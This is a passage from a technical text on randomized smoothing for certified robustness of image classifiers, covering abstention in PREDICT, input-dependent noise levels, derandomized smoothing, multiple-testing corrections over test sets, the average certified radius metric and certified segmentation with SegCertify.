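With α = 0.001 and 100 copies split between two classes, PREDICT needs a vote of at least 67 to 33 to return a class. With 1,000 copies it needs 553 to 447, and with 10,000 it needs about 5,165 to 4,835. PREDICT can also return a class that lacks a majority. If the leading class gets 40 of 100 votes, the runner-up gets 10 and the rest are spread across other classes, PREDICT returns the leader, because a 40 to 10 split would be very unlikely if the two classes were equally probable, whereas CERTIFY would abstain.

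For any given input x, PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. Because its test counts an uneven split in favor of either class, PREDICT can use the same sample to pick the leading class and test it, whereas CERTIFY needs separate samples.

A prediction that matches g may still be the wrong class for the image. Cohen and colleagues measured both whether predictions matched g and whether they were correct on ImageNet, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. They used the most common prediction across 100,000 noisy copies to approximate g's true prediction.

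| Noisy copies | Correct class | Wrong class | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Almost every prediction, right or wrong, matched the stand-in for g. Increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 lowered the abstention rate by 11 percentage points, but only 4 of those points became correct answers and the other 7 became wrong ones. Using 100 copies instead of 10,000 therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, and it cut the time per prediction from 15 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

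Suppose CERTIFY issues a certificate for x, and PREDICT later runs on an altered image inside the certified ball, each with α = 0.001. By the union bound, the probability that CERTIFY issues a false certificate or PREDICT returns a class other than g's is at most 0.002. If neither error occurs, PREDICT returns the certified class or abstains.

### Forcing an abstention inside the certified radius

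An attacker who cannot change g's prediction may still be able to make PREDICT abstain. Suppose a two-class linear classifier with σ = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1.145, and an attacker moves the image 1.1 straight toward the boundary. The certified class then has a probability of 0.536. PREDICT would abstain more than 99% of the time with 100 copies and about 85% of the time with 1,000. With 10,000 copies, it would almost always return the certified class.

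In some applications abstaining is itself harmful, for example if a vehicle stops whenever its classifier gives no answer. Repeated attempts are another risk, because PREDICT draws new noise each time. If an attacker submitted the same image thousands of times and the vote on it was almost even, PREDICT would probably return the wrong class at least once.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the top class keeps a definite lead. By the formula from the last section, keeping the probability of the certified class at q or more reduces the radius from σΦ⁻¹(p_A) to σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the example, suppose PREDICT must return the certified class at least 99.9% of the time. With 100 copies, q must be about 0.8, and the radius drops from 1.145 to about 0.73. With 1,000 copies the radius is about 1.02, and with 10,000 it is about 1.10. The number of copies used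 in deployment affects how much of the certified radius is useful, even though it has no effect on g.

A sound and complete deterministic verifier has no equivalent problem. Once it certifies a ball, the network returns the certified class at every point in that ball, however small the margin, and, rounding errors aside, does so on every run.

### Choosing the noise level for each input

The value of σ is part of the definition of g. In the one-dimensional example, σ = 1 gives a smoothed classifier that returns +1 everywhere, while σ = 0.25 gives one that returns −1 near 0. Each has its own valid certificates. If a program uses σ = 1 at x = 0 and σ = 0.25 at x = 0.1, it returns +1 at 0, where the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.5. That certificate is false for this program, because at 0.1, well inside the radius, 86% of the noisy copies land in the middle interval and the program returns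 −1.

The program evaluates a new function that uses one smoothed classifier at some inputs and another elsewhere. The radius would be wrong even if the program computed every class probability exactly, so the failure probability does not cover this error.

Varying σ across inputs could ease the trade-off between radius and accuracy by using little noise near a decision boundary and more noise far from one. In several papers from 2020 and 2021, including one by Alfarra and colleagues, researchers searched for the σ that gave the largest radius at each test image, then reported the radius from the ordinary formula.

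Súkeník and colleagues show with a two-dimensional counterexample that such radii can be false. The base classifier returns class 1 inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin and class 0 elsewhere. At the point (50, 0), larger values of σ give larger radii, so the search ends at a large σ. With σ = 20, for example, the ordinary formula gives class 0 a radius of about 77, which covers the origin. But if the search at the origin starts from σ = 0.25, it chooses a smaller σ, and the program returns class 1 there. With σ = 20 at every point, the certificate would be true, because the smoothed classifier would also return class 0 at the origin.

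The theorem fails here because its proof compares two noise distributions with the same σ. In high dimensions, even a small difference in σ makes the distributions easy to tell apart. On CIFAR-10, noise vectors are about 27.7 long with σ = 0.5 and about 26.3 long with σ = 0.475, and in both cases the lengths vary by only about 0.35. A base classifier could return one class at the longer distance and another at the shorter one. The prediction would then change with σ = 0.475, even for the same image, and the votes with σ = 0.5 would not show this.

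Súkeník and colleagues calculated how much σ can vary between nearby images under a valid certificate. If p_A is 0.999 on a CIFAR-10 image, no certificate based on p_A alone can cover a nearby image whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original image's σ. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. Meeting these limits is necessary for a certificate, but a useful radius requires the σ values to be even closer. A search that optimizes σ separately for every image does nothing to keep them that close.

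They also derived a valid radius for cases where σ changes slowly. The user must first prove a limit on how fast σ changes, such as about 1% per unit of distance. The procedure then checks the largest and smallest values σ could have at each distance and stops where either could allow another class to win. The resulting radius is never larger than the ordinary one for the same σ and p_A.

In their experiments, σ depended on an image's average distance from its 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this gave better certified accuracy than a constant σ at low noise levels, but generally worse results at high ones. Numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet.

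Alfarra and colleagues later proposed a different repair, in which the program stores each certified ball and returns the same class for every later input inside it. It shrinks new balls so that they do not overlap with old ones. This prevents contradictions within one session, but Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers depend on the order in which images arrive. Two phones with the same network could store different balls and give different answers for the same image. The smoothing formula is also no longer needed, since the stored balls alone enforce the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, they argue, a program could assign every test image a radius of 4 or 5, and the balls would probably never overlap.

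### An average that a computer can evaluate exactly

If the noise can take only a small number of values, a program can run f on all of them and compute the average exactly. Voráček notes that researchers often call this derandomized smoothing. Images contain thousands of numbers, so if each had its own independent noise value, even a few possible values per number would produce far too many combinations to try.

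Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, solved this problem for the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. Their method replaces each pixel value with a coarser one. For each value, it chooses a split point s between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the amount of noise and is at least 0.5 in the simplest version. If s is below 1, s divides the range from 0 to 1 into two parts, and the method replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of its part. If s is above 1, the method replaces the value with 0.5, which removes all information about it.

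Suppose pixel values can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and 2λ = 1.25. The possible split points lie halfway between neighboring values, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 and 1.125. If an attacker changes a pixel from 0.25 to 0.5, the coarse value changes only when the split point is 0.375 and stays the same for the other four.

In general, changing one pixel value by δᵢ affects a fraction |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the split points. By the union bound, the fraction of split-point choices for which at least one pixel is affected is at most the sum of these fractions, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). For every other choice, f receives the same input and returns the same class, so the probability of each class can change by at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ). The leading class stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖₁ is less than the certified radius, λ(p_A − p_B).

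The union bound does not require the split points of different pixels to be independent, so a single number can determine all of them. Levine and Feizi give each pixel a fixed offset, chosen at random during training and stored with the classifier. To make a noisy copy, the program adds one shared number to every offset and wraps the result around if it exceeds 2λ. With pixel values in steps of 1/255, the shared number has 2λ × 255 possible values. At the highest noise level they tested, λ is about 6.06, so 3,091 runs of f give the exact average. With independent split points, a CIFAR-10 image would require 3,091 to the power of 3,072 runs for an exact average.

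If all pixels had the same split point, it would be above 1 about 92% of the time with λ = 6.06, and every pixel in those copies would be 0.5. The offsets give pixels different split points, so each copy keeps some information about roughly 8% of the pixel values, and which pixels these are changes from copy to copy.

Ordinary additive noise does not allow this shortcut. Levine and Feizi show this by adding the same random number to both coordinates of the inputs (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Suppose f outputs 1 if the first coordinate exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The shared noise does not change the difference between the coordinates, which is 0.6 for the first input and 0.2 for the second, so the averaged outputs are 1 and 0. With independent noise of the same size, the average could change by at most 0.4.

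On CIFAR-10, they compared their method with the best previous l1 certificates, which came from uniform additive noise and 100,000 random samples. Each figure below is the best result across 15 noise levels and two training methods.

| l1 radius | Certified accuracy, random sampling | Certified accuracy, exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| 2.0 | 47.1% | 51.3% |
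| 3.0 | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| 4.0 | 27.1% | 36.5% |

Each sampling-based certificate had a failure probability of 0.001, while the exact certificates had none. At the highest noise level, certification took 0.41 seconds per image with the exact method and 13.44 seconds with sampling. The exact method also did better at all three noise levels tested on ImageNet.

Removing the sampling error explains only part of the improvement. To separate the causes, Levine and Feizi also tested split points that were random and independent. At moderate noise levels, these did about as well as additive noise, so most of the gain came from computing the average exactly. An exact average gives the true share of every class, so it can certify the top class even when that class has less than half of the votes. At high noise levels, most of the gain came from the new kind of noise. With additive noise, the network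 has to learn to ignore a wide range of uninformative pixel values, while with split points it only has to ignore 0.5.

Because a computer can evaluate this smoothed classifier exactly, there is no separate sampled classifier, and a near tie no longer forces an abstention. The certificate still covers only the average, not f run on the original image or on a single coarse copy. A deployed system therefore has to use the stored offsets and run f on every copy, up to 3,091 times for each prediction. The guarantee also covers only images whose pixel values lie on the permitted steps, as they do in standard image files.

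Levine and Feizi left open whether their approach extends to other norms. They cited a deterministic method for the l2 norm by Kao and colleagues, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. To make it practical, Kao and colleagues limited how fast the output of the network's early layers can change with the input, and applied smoothing only to a small set of values computed deeper in the network. They considered their method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

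## Combining certificates over a test set

Published results usually cover a whole test set. Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY on 500 ImageNet photographs, every hundredth image in the validation set. They reported a certified accuracy of 49%, or about 245 photographs, at radius 0.5 for a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25. Each run had a failure probability of 0.001, and the meaning of the 49% depends on how these probabilities combine.

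### What 500 certificates guarantee together

Expected values add up even when the events are related, so the expected number of false certificates among the 500 is at most 0.5.

The claim that none of the certificates is false is much stronger. The union bound limits the probability of at least one false certificate to 0.5. If the 500 runs are independent and each fails with a probability of exactly 0.001, the maximum permitted, that probability is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. Cohen and colleagues also certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For that many images, the union bound is 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Under the same assumptions of independence and maximum failure rate, the probability of at least one false certificate is about 0.99995.

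Most readers of a figure like 49% need to know that at least a certain share of the images really are classified correctly throughout the ball. A few false certificates hardly change that share.

### Approximate and true certified accuracy

Cohen and colleagues define the certified accuracy of g at radius r as the share of test images for which g returns the correct class everywhere within r of the image. Because they can only sample g, they report the approximate certified accuracy, the share of images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius of at least r. The 49% is one of these approximate figures, and it may well be too low because g's true radius is often larger than the certified one. It can be too high only if some certificates are false.

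Their Theorem 6 turns the approximate figure into a lower bound on the true one. Suppose that g is not both correct and robust at radius r on m_bad of the m test images. CERTIFY counts each of these by mistake with probability at most α. If the noise is independent from image to image, the number of mistakes is a sum of independent yes-or-no events with a mean of at most α·m_bad. Bernstein's inequality limits how far such a sum is likely to rise above its mean. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the number of mistakes is at most

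α·m_bad + √(2·m_bad·α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)) + ln(1/ρ)/3.

Here ρ is the failure probability the user accepts for the claim about the whole set. Nobody knows m_bad, but it cannot exceed m. With m = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, the three terms are at most 0.5, 2.63 and 2.30, so with probability at least 0.999, CERTIFY counted at most five images by mistake.

Subtracting the mistakes from Y, the number of images that CERTIFY counted, and rearranging gives the theorem:

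true certified accuracy ≥ (Y/m − α − √(2α(1 − α)·ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)) / (1 − α).

For Y/m = 0.49 the right-hand side is 0.4796, so with probability at least 0.999 the true certified accuracy is at least about 48%. Cohen and colleagues plotted this bound next to the approximate accuracy, and the two lines almost overlap. They considered the difference negligible and left the correction out of their other results.

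The theorem applies to one radius at a time, but a small change to the argument extends it to the whole curve. Whether a certificate is true doesn't depend on which radius we look up on the graph, so Bernstein's inequality also limits the total number of false certificates among the 500 to five. Lowering the entire curve by five images, or one percentage point, gives a bound that holds at every radius at once with probability at least 0.999.

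| With α = 0.001 for each image | 500 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of false certificates | At most 0.5 | At most 10 |
| Probability of at least one, by the union bound | At most 0.5 | No limit |
| Probability of at least one, if each run fails independently with probability 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.99995 |
| Number of false certificates, with probability 0.999 and independent noise | At most 5 | At most 24 |
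| That number as a share of the test set | 1% | 0.24% |

As the test set grows, the claim that every certificate is true becomes hopeless, while the claim about the share becomes more precise.

Theorem 6 treats the 500 photographs as fixed, and its probability covers only the noise. If they are a random sample, the 49% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points as an estimate for ImageNet photographs in general, roughly four times the correction for false certificates. A larger sample would reduce this margin, but certifying even 500 images takes about 15 hours.

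### When the images share their noise

Theorem 6 requires independent noise for different images, while the union bound does not. A program that resets its random seed before every image uses the same noise vectors for all of them. Each certificate still has a failure probability of 0.001, but one unlucky set of vectors could produce many false certificates.

The expected number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, so by Markov's inequality the probability of ten or more is at most 0.5/10 = 0.05. If CERTIFY counted 245 images, a user could then be 95% confident that at least 236 of them were correct. This limit is weaker than the one for independent noise, where the binomial distribution gives at least 243 at the same confidence. At 99.9% confidence, Markov's inequality gives no useful limit for 500 images.

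Some procedures have to use the same random draws for every test example. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) certifies predictions against an attacker who alters the training data. The method trains many models on random subsets of the data, and the same models vote on every test example. The paper's theorem limits the probability of even one incorrect certificate in the test set to α. An α of 0.001 is therefore a much stronger guarantee there than for CERTIFY, where it applies to each image separately.

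### The price of a joint guarantee

CERTIFY can also give a joint guarantee if the user divides the total risk equally among the images (the Bonferroni correction). For 10,000 images and a total risk of 0.001, each image gets an α of 10⁻⁷. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the largest radius it can certify drops from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

The number of copies needed grows slowly as α shrinks. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) approximates the gap between the observed share p of agreeing copies and its lower bound as z√(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of copies and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α. To keep the gap the same, n must grow in proportion to z², which for small α is roughly proportional to log(1/α). For CERTIFY's one-sided bound, z is 3.09 when α is 0.001 and 5.20 when α is 10⁻⁷, so making α 10,000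 times smaller takes only about 2.8 times as many copies. Keeping the ceiling at 3.81σ takes 2.3 times as many, or about 233,000.

The same reduction in α shrinks the average certified radius more when there are fewer copies. Seferis and colleagues estimate that, if most images have a p_A above 0.7, sampling n copies gives about 1 − 1.64z/√n of the average radius that unlimited samples would give. With 100,000 copies, lowering α from 0.001 to 10⁻⁷ reduces this share from about 98% to 97%. With 1,000 copies, it drops from 84% to 73%. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α when they used 100,000 copies.

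If the user only wants to know which images are robust at one fixed radius, they can use Holm's correction, which is slightly less conservative than dividing α equally among the images. The user ranks the images by the strength of their evidence, tests the strongest at α/10,000 and the next at α/9,999, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) describes Holm's correction as strictly better than the Bonferroni correction. But if half of the images pass, the last one to pass is tested at only about twice the α it would get from equal division, which hardly changes the radius. The same corrections apply to joint claims about the pixels of one image.

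### The share of issued certificates that are false

Someone who relies on certificates may care less about the whole test set than about the certificates that CERTIFY issues. The share of these that are false can be much higher than α. Suppose a user tests 10,000 images at radius 0.5, and g is robust at that radius on only 200 of them. The other 9,800 can produce up to 9.8 false certificates on average. If all 200 robust images also receive certificates, CERTIFY issues about 210, and almost 5% of them are false. The share rises to about 9% if CERTIFY misses half of the robust images, and to 100% of any certificates issued if no image is robust.

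A user does not know how many images are robust but can see how many certificates CERTIFY issued. The expected number of false certificates is at most α times the number of images tested. Dividing this maximum by the number of certificates issued gives a rough idea of how large a share of them could be false. With α = 0.001, the result is 10/210, or about 5%, for 210 certificates from 10,000 images, and 0.5/245, or 0.2%, for Cohen and colleagues' 245 out of 500. Readers cannot make this check if a publication reports only the certified images and not the number tested.

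*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) found the same pattern in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from recorded data. Its certificates bound how often safety violations occur, and its theorem allows a false certificate in up to 10% of draws of the calibration data. On tasks where the selected data could not meet the safety limit, the procedure rarely issued certificates. The false certificate rate was 0.4% on one such task and 4.7% on another, both well below 10%. But the few certificates it issued came disproportionately from lucky draws. The paper recommends treating the certification rate as a signal of trustworthiness, but it measured that rate by resampling, which a user with a single calibration sample cannot do.

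For image classifiers, 9.8 is probably far too high. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires p_A of at least 0.841. An image with p_A of exactly 0.84 falls just short, and CERTIFY would certify it at that radius with probability of only about 0.00001. The error rate approaches 0.001 only for images whose p_A is even closer to the threshold, and a test set is likely to contain few of them. Nobody can tell which images these are, so the guaranteed limit remains 9.8.

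Users who want a guarantee about the issued certificates can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of those certificates that are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) recommends this approach for certifying the settings of a trained model when there are so many candidates that ruling out every error would be too conservative.

The standard method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sets a limit that depends on how many images pass. For each image, the user calculates the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if p_A were only at the threshold for the chosen radius. To keep the expected share of false certificates to 1% when testing 10,000 images, the user issues k certificates only if the probability for each of those k images is at most k × 0.01/10,000. This limit is 0.0002 if 200 images pass and 0.0049 if 4,900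 pass. The method is stricter than CERTIFY's usual 0.001 when robust images are rare and more lenient when they are common.

### An endless stream of images

A deployed classifier has no fixed test set. If it uses α = 0.001 for every image, the upper bound on the expected number of false certificates grows by one with every thousand images. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) points out that testing every item at the same level gives no control over the number of false discoveries made over time.

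One remedy is to divide a fixed total risk among the images as they arrive. *Online multiple testing with super-uniformity reward* (2021) describes the usual scheme, which multiplies the total by a sequence of fractions that add up to 1, such as 1/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th image, which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. With a total risk of 0.001, the probability of ever issuing a false certificate is at most 0.001, however long the stream lasts.

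The allowance for each new image shrinks toward zero. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for the point after which a procedure rejects almost no more hypotheses. In smoothing, a rejected hypothesis corresponds to an issued certificate. The problem is serious when each test comes with a fixed amount of data, but a smoothing program can always draw more noisy copies. In the example above, the millionth image gets an α of about 10⁻¹⁵. With 100,000 copies, its maximum certifiable radius is still about 3.39σ, and 500,000 copies would bring it back to 3.81σ.

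The program must use new noise for each image, because the stream may include images from an attacker who has seen earlier results. If it reused the same noise, the attacker might learn enough about that noise to choose an image for which it produces a misleading count. The failure probability of 0.001 would then not hold even for that one image.

Other schemes limit the false discovery rate and restore part of the risk allowance after each discovery. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, prove such limits for sequences that may be infinite, with each decision based on the earlier ones. If many of a classifier's images are certified, testing could therefore continue without using up the allowance.

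*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* gives up the guarantee for each image in return for speed. Its method, ProxC, runs the network once to decide whether to approve a prediction, instead of about 1,950 times. The user first adjusts ProxC on a set of unlabeled images. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that on average, at most a share α of future inputs will be approved even though an attacker has changed the prediction. In an ImageNet experiment with α = 0.05, ProxC approved 56% of the images, so the guarantee would allow up to about 9% of approvals to be false. The limit is also an average over possible adjustment sets, and it does not hold separately for each class or group of images. The guarantee would not apply to a stream that contained far more difficult images than the adjustment set.

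### Proofs combine without loss

A sound deterministic verifier requires none of this accounting. Even if only 200 of 10,000 images are robust, every certificate it issues is correct, so the number of certified images is a lower bound on the number of robust ones, with no failure probability. The same is true of smoothed classifiers that a computer can evaluate exactly, such as Levine and Feizi's. A bug in the verifier could still make many certificates false at once, and no calculation with α would account for that.

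Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a deterministic method by Wong and colleagues on the full CIFAR-10 test set. They plotted approximate certified accuracy for smoothing and certified accuracy for the deterministic method. By Theorem 6, converting the approximate figures into lower bounds would lower them by about a quarter of a percentage point. That difference is too small to explain smoothing's advantage, which Cohen and colleagues describe as substantial at every radius for their larger network.

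### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize a test set with a single number, the average certified radius. Each image contributes its certified radius, or zero if the classifier gets it wrong or abstains. The average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. False certificates hardly affect it. With the usual settings, no certified radius can exceed 3.81σ, so false certificates can add at most 0.001 × 3.81σ to the expected average, or about 0.002 when σ is 0.5.

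A more serious problem is that a classifier that ignores its input can have an arbitrarily large average, as Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. If there are K classes, the most common one includes at least 1/K of the test images. A classifier that always returns this class is right on those images and gives the same answer for every noisy copy, so each of them gets the maximum radius, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). Its average is therefore at least this maximum divided by K, which grows without limit as the number of copies n increases.

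In practice the growth is extremely slow. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, the constant classifier's average is only 0.38, and raising it to 1 would take about 10²⁴ copies. The problem is much worse with two classes. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one whose p_A for the correct class is 0.9 on every image, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The last row below extends their calculation to the usual number of copies.

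| Noisy copies | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies grows, although neither classifier changes. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has a much higher average, even though it is wrong on half of the images and the other classifier is right on all of them. Deterministic verification would not solve this, because the constant classifier's exact radius is infinite, and so is its average. Using a limited number of samples only makes the problem less visible by keeping the average finite.

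The average radius also depends much more on easy images than on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases an image's radius from about 2.33σ to 3.09σ, which adds as much to the average as raising another image's radius from 0 to 0.76σ. Raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing, because CERTIFY still abstains.

To find out whether this has influenced research, Sun and colleagues examined networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several methods. Compared with ordinary training on noisy images, the methods with higher averages gave more images a p_A close to 1, but also gave more images a p_A close to 0. They also measured the size of the training gradient, which indicates how strongly an image influences the network's weights. The average gradient for easy images was 0.45 times that for hard ones under ordinary noise training, and 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the existing method with the highest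 average.

They then built a training method that deliberately favors easy images. After an initial period, it discards images with a low p_A, which removed 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1. It trains more often on images with large certified radii and searches for noise vectors that still make the network fail on easy images. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5.

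| Training method | Average radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method had the highest average at all three noise levels tested on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it achieved 85% to 97% of the improvement earlier methods had made over ordinary noise training.

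The table also shows real progress at larger radii. At radius 1.5, both newer methods certify about three times as many images as ordinary noise training. Someone who needs protection at that distance might reasonably accept lower accuracy at radius 0. The average does not show this trade-off. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the progress, but give the example of a face recognition system that scores well while persistently failing on some faces.

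Of 13 papers surveyed from major conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten modified the network and claimed the best results to date. Seven of these based the claim only on the average radius, without an improvement at every radius.

For a fixed number of copies and a fixed α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the highest certified accuracy that any σ achieves at each radius. Researchers who train networks for deterministic verification already report results this way, so the figures are easier to compare. If the number of copies may vary, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with many copies of each image, such as 100,000.

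A reader can use that distribution to estimate certified accuracy for other settings without running the network again. For example, Sun and colleagues calculate that an image needs a p_A of at least 0.81 for a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, only 100 copies and α = 0.01. Their CIFAR-10 network reached that value on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore the expected certified accuracy.

This figure is a forecast and has no failure probability of its own. It treats the measured values of p_A as exact, but a real run with 100 copies would vary by chance. Under the paper's criterion, one network is better than another only if it has a larger share of images above every value of p_A from 0.5 upward, so some comparisons have no winner. With σ = 0.5, the paper's own method had the highest average radius but was the worst of those compared at values of p_A below 0.75.

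## Certifying every pixel of one image

In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of an image with the kind of object it shows, such as road, car or person. Images in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, are 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so certifying every label in one image means making about two million claims. If CERTIFY were run separately on each pixel with α = 0.001, the guarantee would allow an average of about 2,100 false certificates per image.

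Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, explain why two simple approaches fail. One treats the labels of all pixels together as a single class. Changing any pixel's label then produces a different class, so no class is likely to get a majority. If 100 pixels each keep their label in 99% of noisy copies, independently, all 100 keep their labels in only about 37% of copies. The other certifies each pixel and reports the smallest radius, so a single unstable pixel at the edge of a car can make the method abstain on the whole image. Their method, SegCertify, abstains on unstable pixels and certifies the rest.

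### SegCertify step by step

The user first chooses a threshold τ, which is at least one half and below 1. One run of f labels every pixel of a noisy copy, so all the pixels can share the same copies. SegCertify then has five steps:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies (10 for the street scenes) and take the most frequent label of each pixel as a guess.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how often each pixel receives its guessed label.
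3. For each pixel, calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a count at least this high if the label's true probability were exactly τ.
4. Apply a correction for multiple tests to decide which p-values are low enough.
5. Return the guessed labels of the pixels that pass, abstain on the others, and report one radius for the whole image, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25, a τ of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.17, and a τ of 0.95 gives 0.41. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α. So with probability at least 1 − α, every passing pixel's guessed label has a true probability above τ, and no perturbation shorter than the radius changes any of those pixels' smoothed labels.

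In a stronger theorem, Fischer and colleagues state that each certified pixel keeps its label throughout the ball, even for a model that abstains whenever the top probability is τ or less. However, their proof relies on the smoothing theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which guarantees that the label's probability stays above one half but not above τ. With σ = 0.25, moving the image by 0.1 can lower a probability of 0.75 to 0.61. The pixel's most likely label stays the same, but SegCertify would probably abstain on it. An attacker may therefore be able to force abstentions inside the radius, as with PREDICT.

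### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

As with a test set, the Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with α/N, where N is now the number of pixels. Holm's step-down correction compares the lowest p-value with α/N, the next lowest with α/(N − 1), the one after that with α/(N − 2), and so on until a pixel fails. The table shows both corrections for five pixels with 100 noisy copies of the image, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.01.

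| Votes for the guessed label | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.0000001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | Passes both |
| 90 | 0.00014 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | Passes both |
| 87 | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 0.0033 | Passes Holm only |
| 86 | 0.0054 | 0.002 | 0.005 | Fails both |
| 86 | 0.0054 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Fails both, because Holm has already stopped |

To see why Holm's correction is valid, suppose that m of the N pixels have a true probability of τ or less and so should not pass. By the union bound, the chance that any of these m pixels has a p-value of α/m or less is at most α. If none does, then when the procedure reaches the first of them, at least m pixels are still untested, so the limit is at most α/m. That pixel fails and the procedure stops, so none of the m pixels passes.

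The pixels share the same noisy copies, so their tests are dependent. If f mistakes a truck for a bus in one copy, thousands of neighboring pixels lose a vote together. The correction still holds because the union bound does not require independence, as with images that share their noise. Each pixel's p-value requires only that the copies be independent of one another, which they are. Some corrections use the dependence to allow looser limits, but Fischer and colleagues consider the required resampling infeasible for so many pixels.

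A joint guarantee is again only modestly harder to obtain. With 100 copies, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, a single pixel certified alone needs 89 votes. To certify a whole Cityscapes image with the Bonferroni correction, each pixel needs 98. Holm's threshold also starts at 98 but drops to 97 once about 77% of the pixels have passed. In the experiments, switching from Holm to Bonferroni usually lowered accuracy by no more than about 0.2 percentage points, and by 1.25 points in the most affected case.

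A higher threshold τ requires more copies. If all n copies agree, the p-value is τⁿ, so with 300 copies no pixel of a Cityscapes image can pass when τ is above about 0.931. Fischer and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed.

Holm's argument also requires a threshold that does not depend on the votes. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* uses Holm's sequence of limits to compute a separate Clopper-Pearson bound for each pixel. These bounds are not jointly valid in general, although the paper describes them that way. Suppose two pixels have labels with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.6. With many copies, the first pixel almost always has more votes, so its bound gets a failure probability of α/2 and the other gets α. The chance that at least one bound is too high can then be close to 1.5α. For 41,500 pixels in a fixed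 order, about the number in the paper's smaller images, the failure probabilities add up to about 11α. Dividing α equally among the pixels makes the bounds jointly valid, and with 10,000 or more copies it lowers them only slightly.

Users who can tolerate a few errors can relax the guarantee. Fischer and colleagues describe a correction that limits the probability of more than b errors. In simulations with a million pixels, allowing one error greatly increased the number of pixels that SegCertify could certify.

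### Results on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 Cityscapes images, using a network trained with noise of σ = 0.25. They also tried shrinking each noisy image before running the network and enlarging the result afterward. The last row uses τ = 0.95 and 500 copies, and the others use τ = 0.75 and 100 copies.

| Width and height given to the network | σ | Radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Abstentions | Time per image |
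|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 93 s |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 92 s |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 76 s |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 76 s |
| Quarter | 0.25 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 s |

At full size, a network trained without noise was 97% accurate, and the noise-trained network was 91% accurate without certification. Shrinking the image helps most at σ = 0.5 because it averages out much of the noise. Results were weaker on Pascal Context, which has more varied photographs and 59 classes. Certified accuracy there was 55% at radius 0.17, and the method abstained on 22% of the pixels.

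### Coarser labels for unstable pixels

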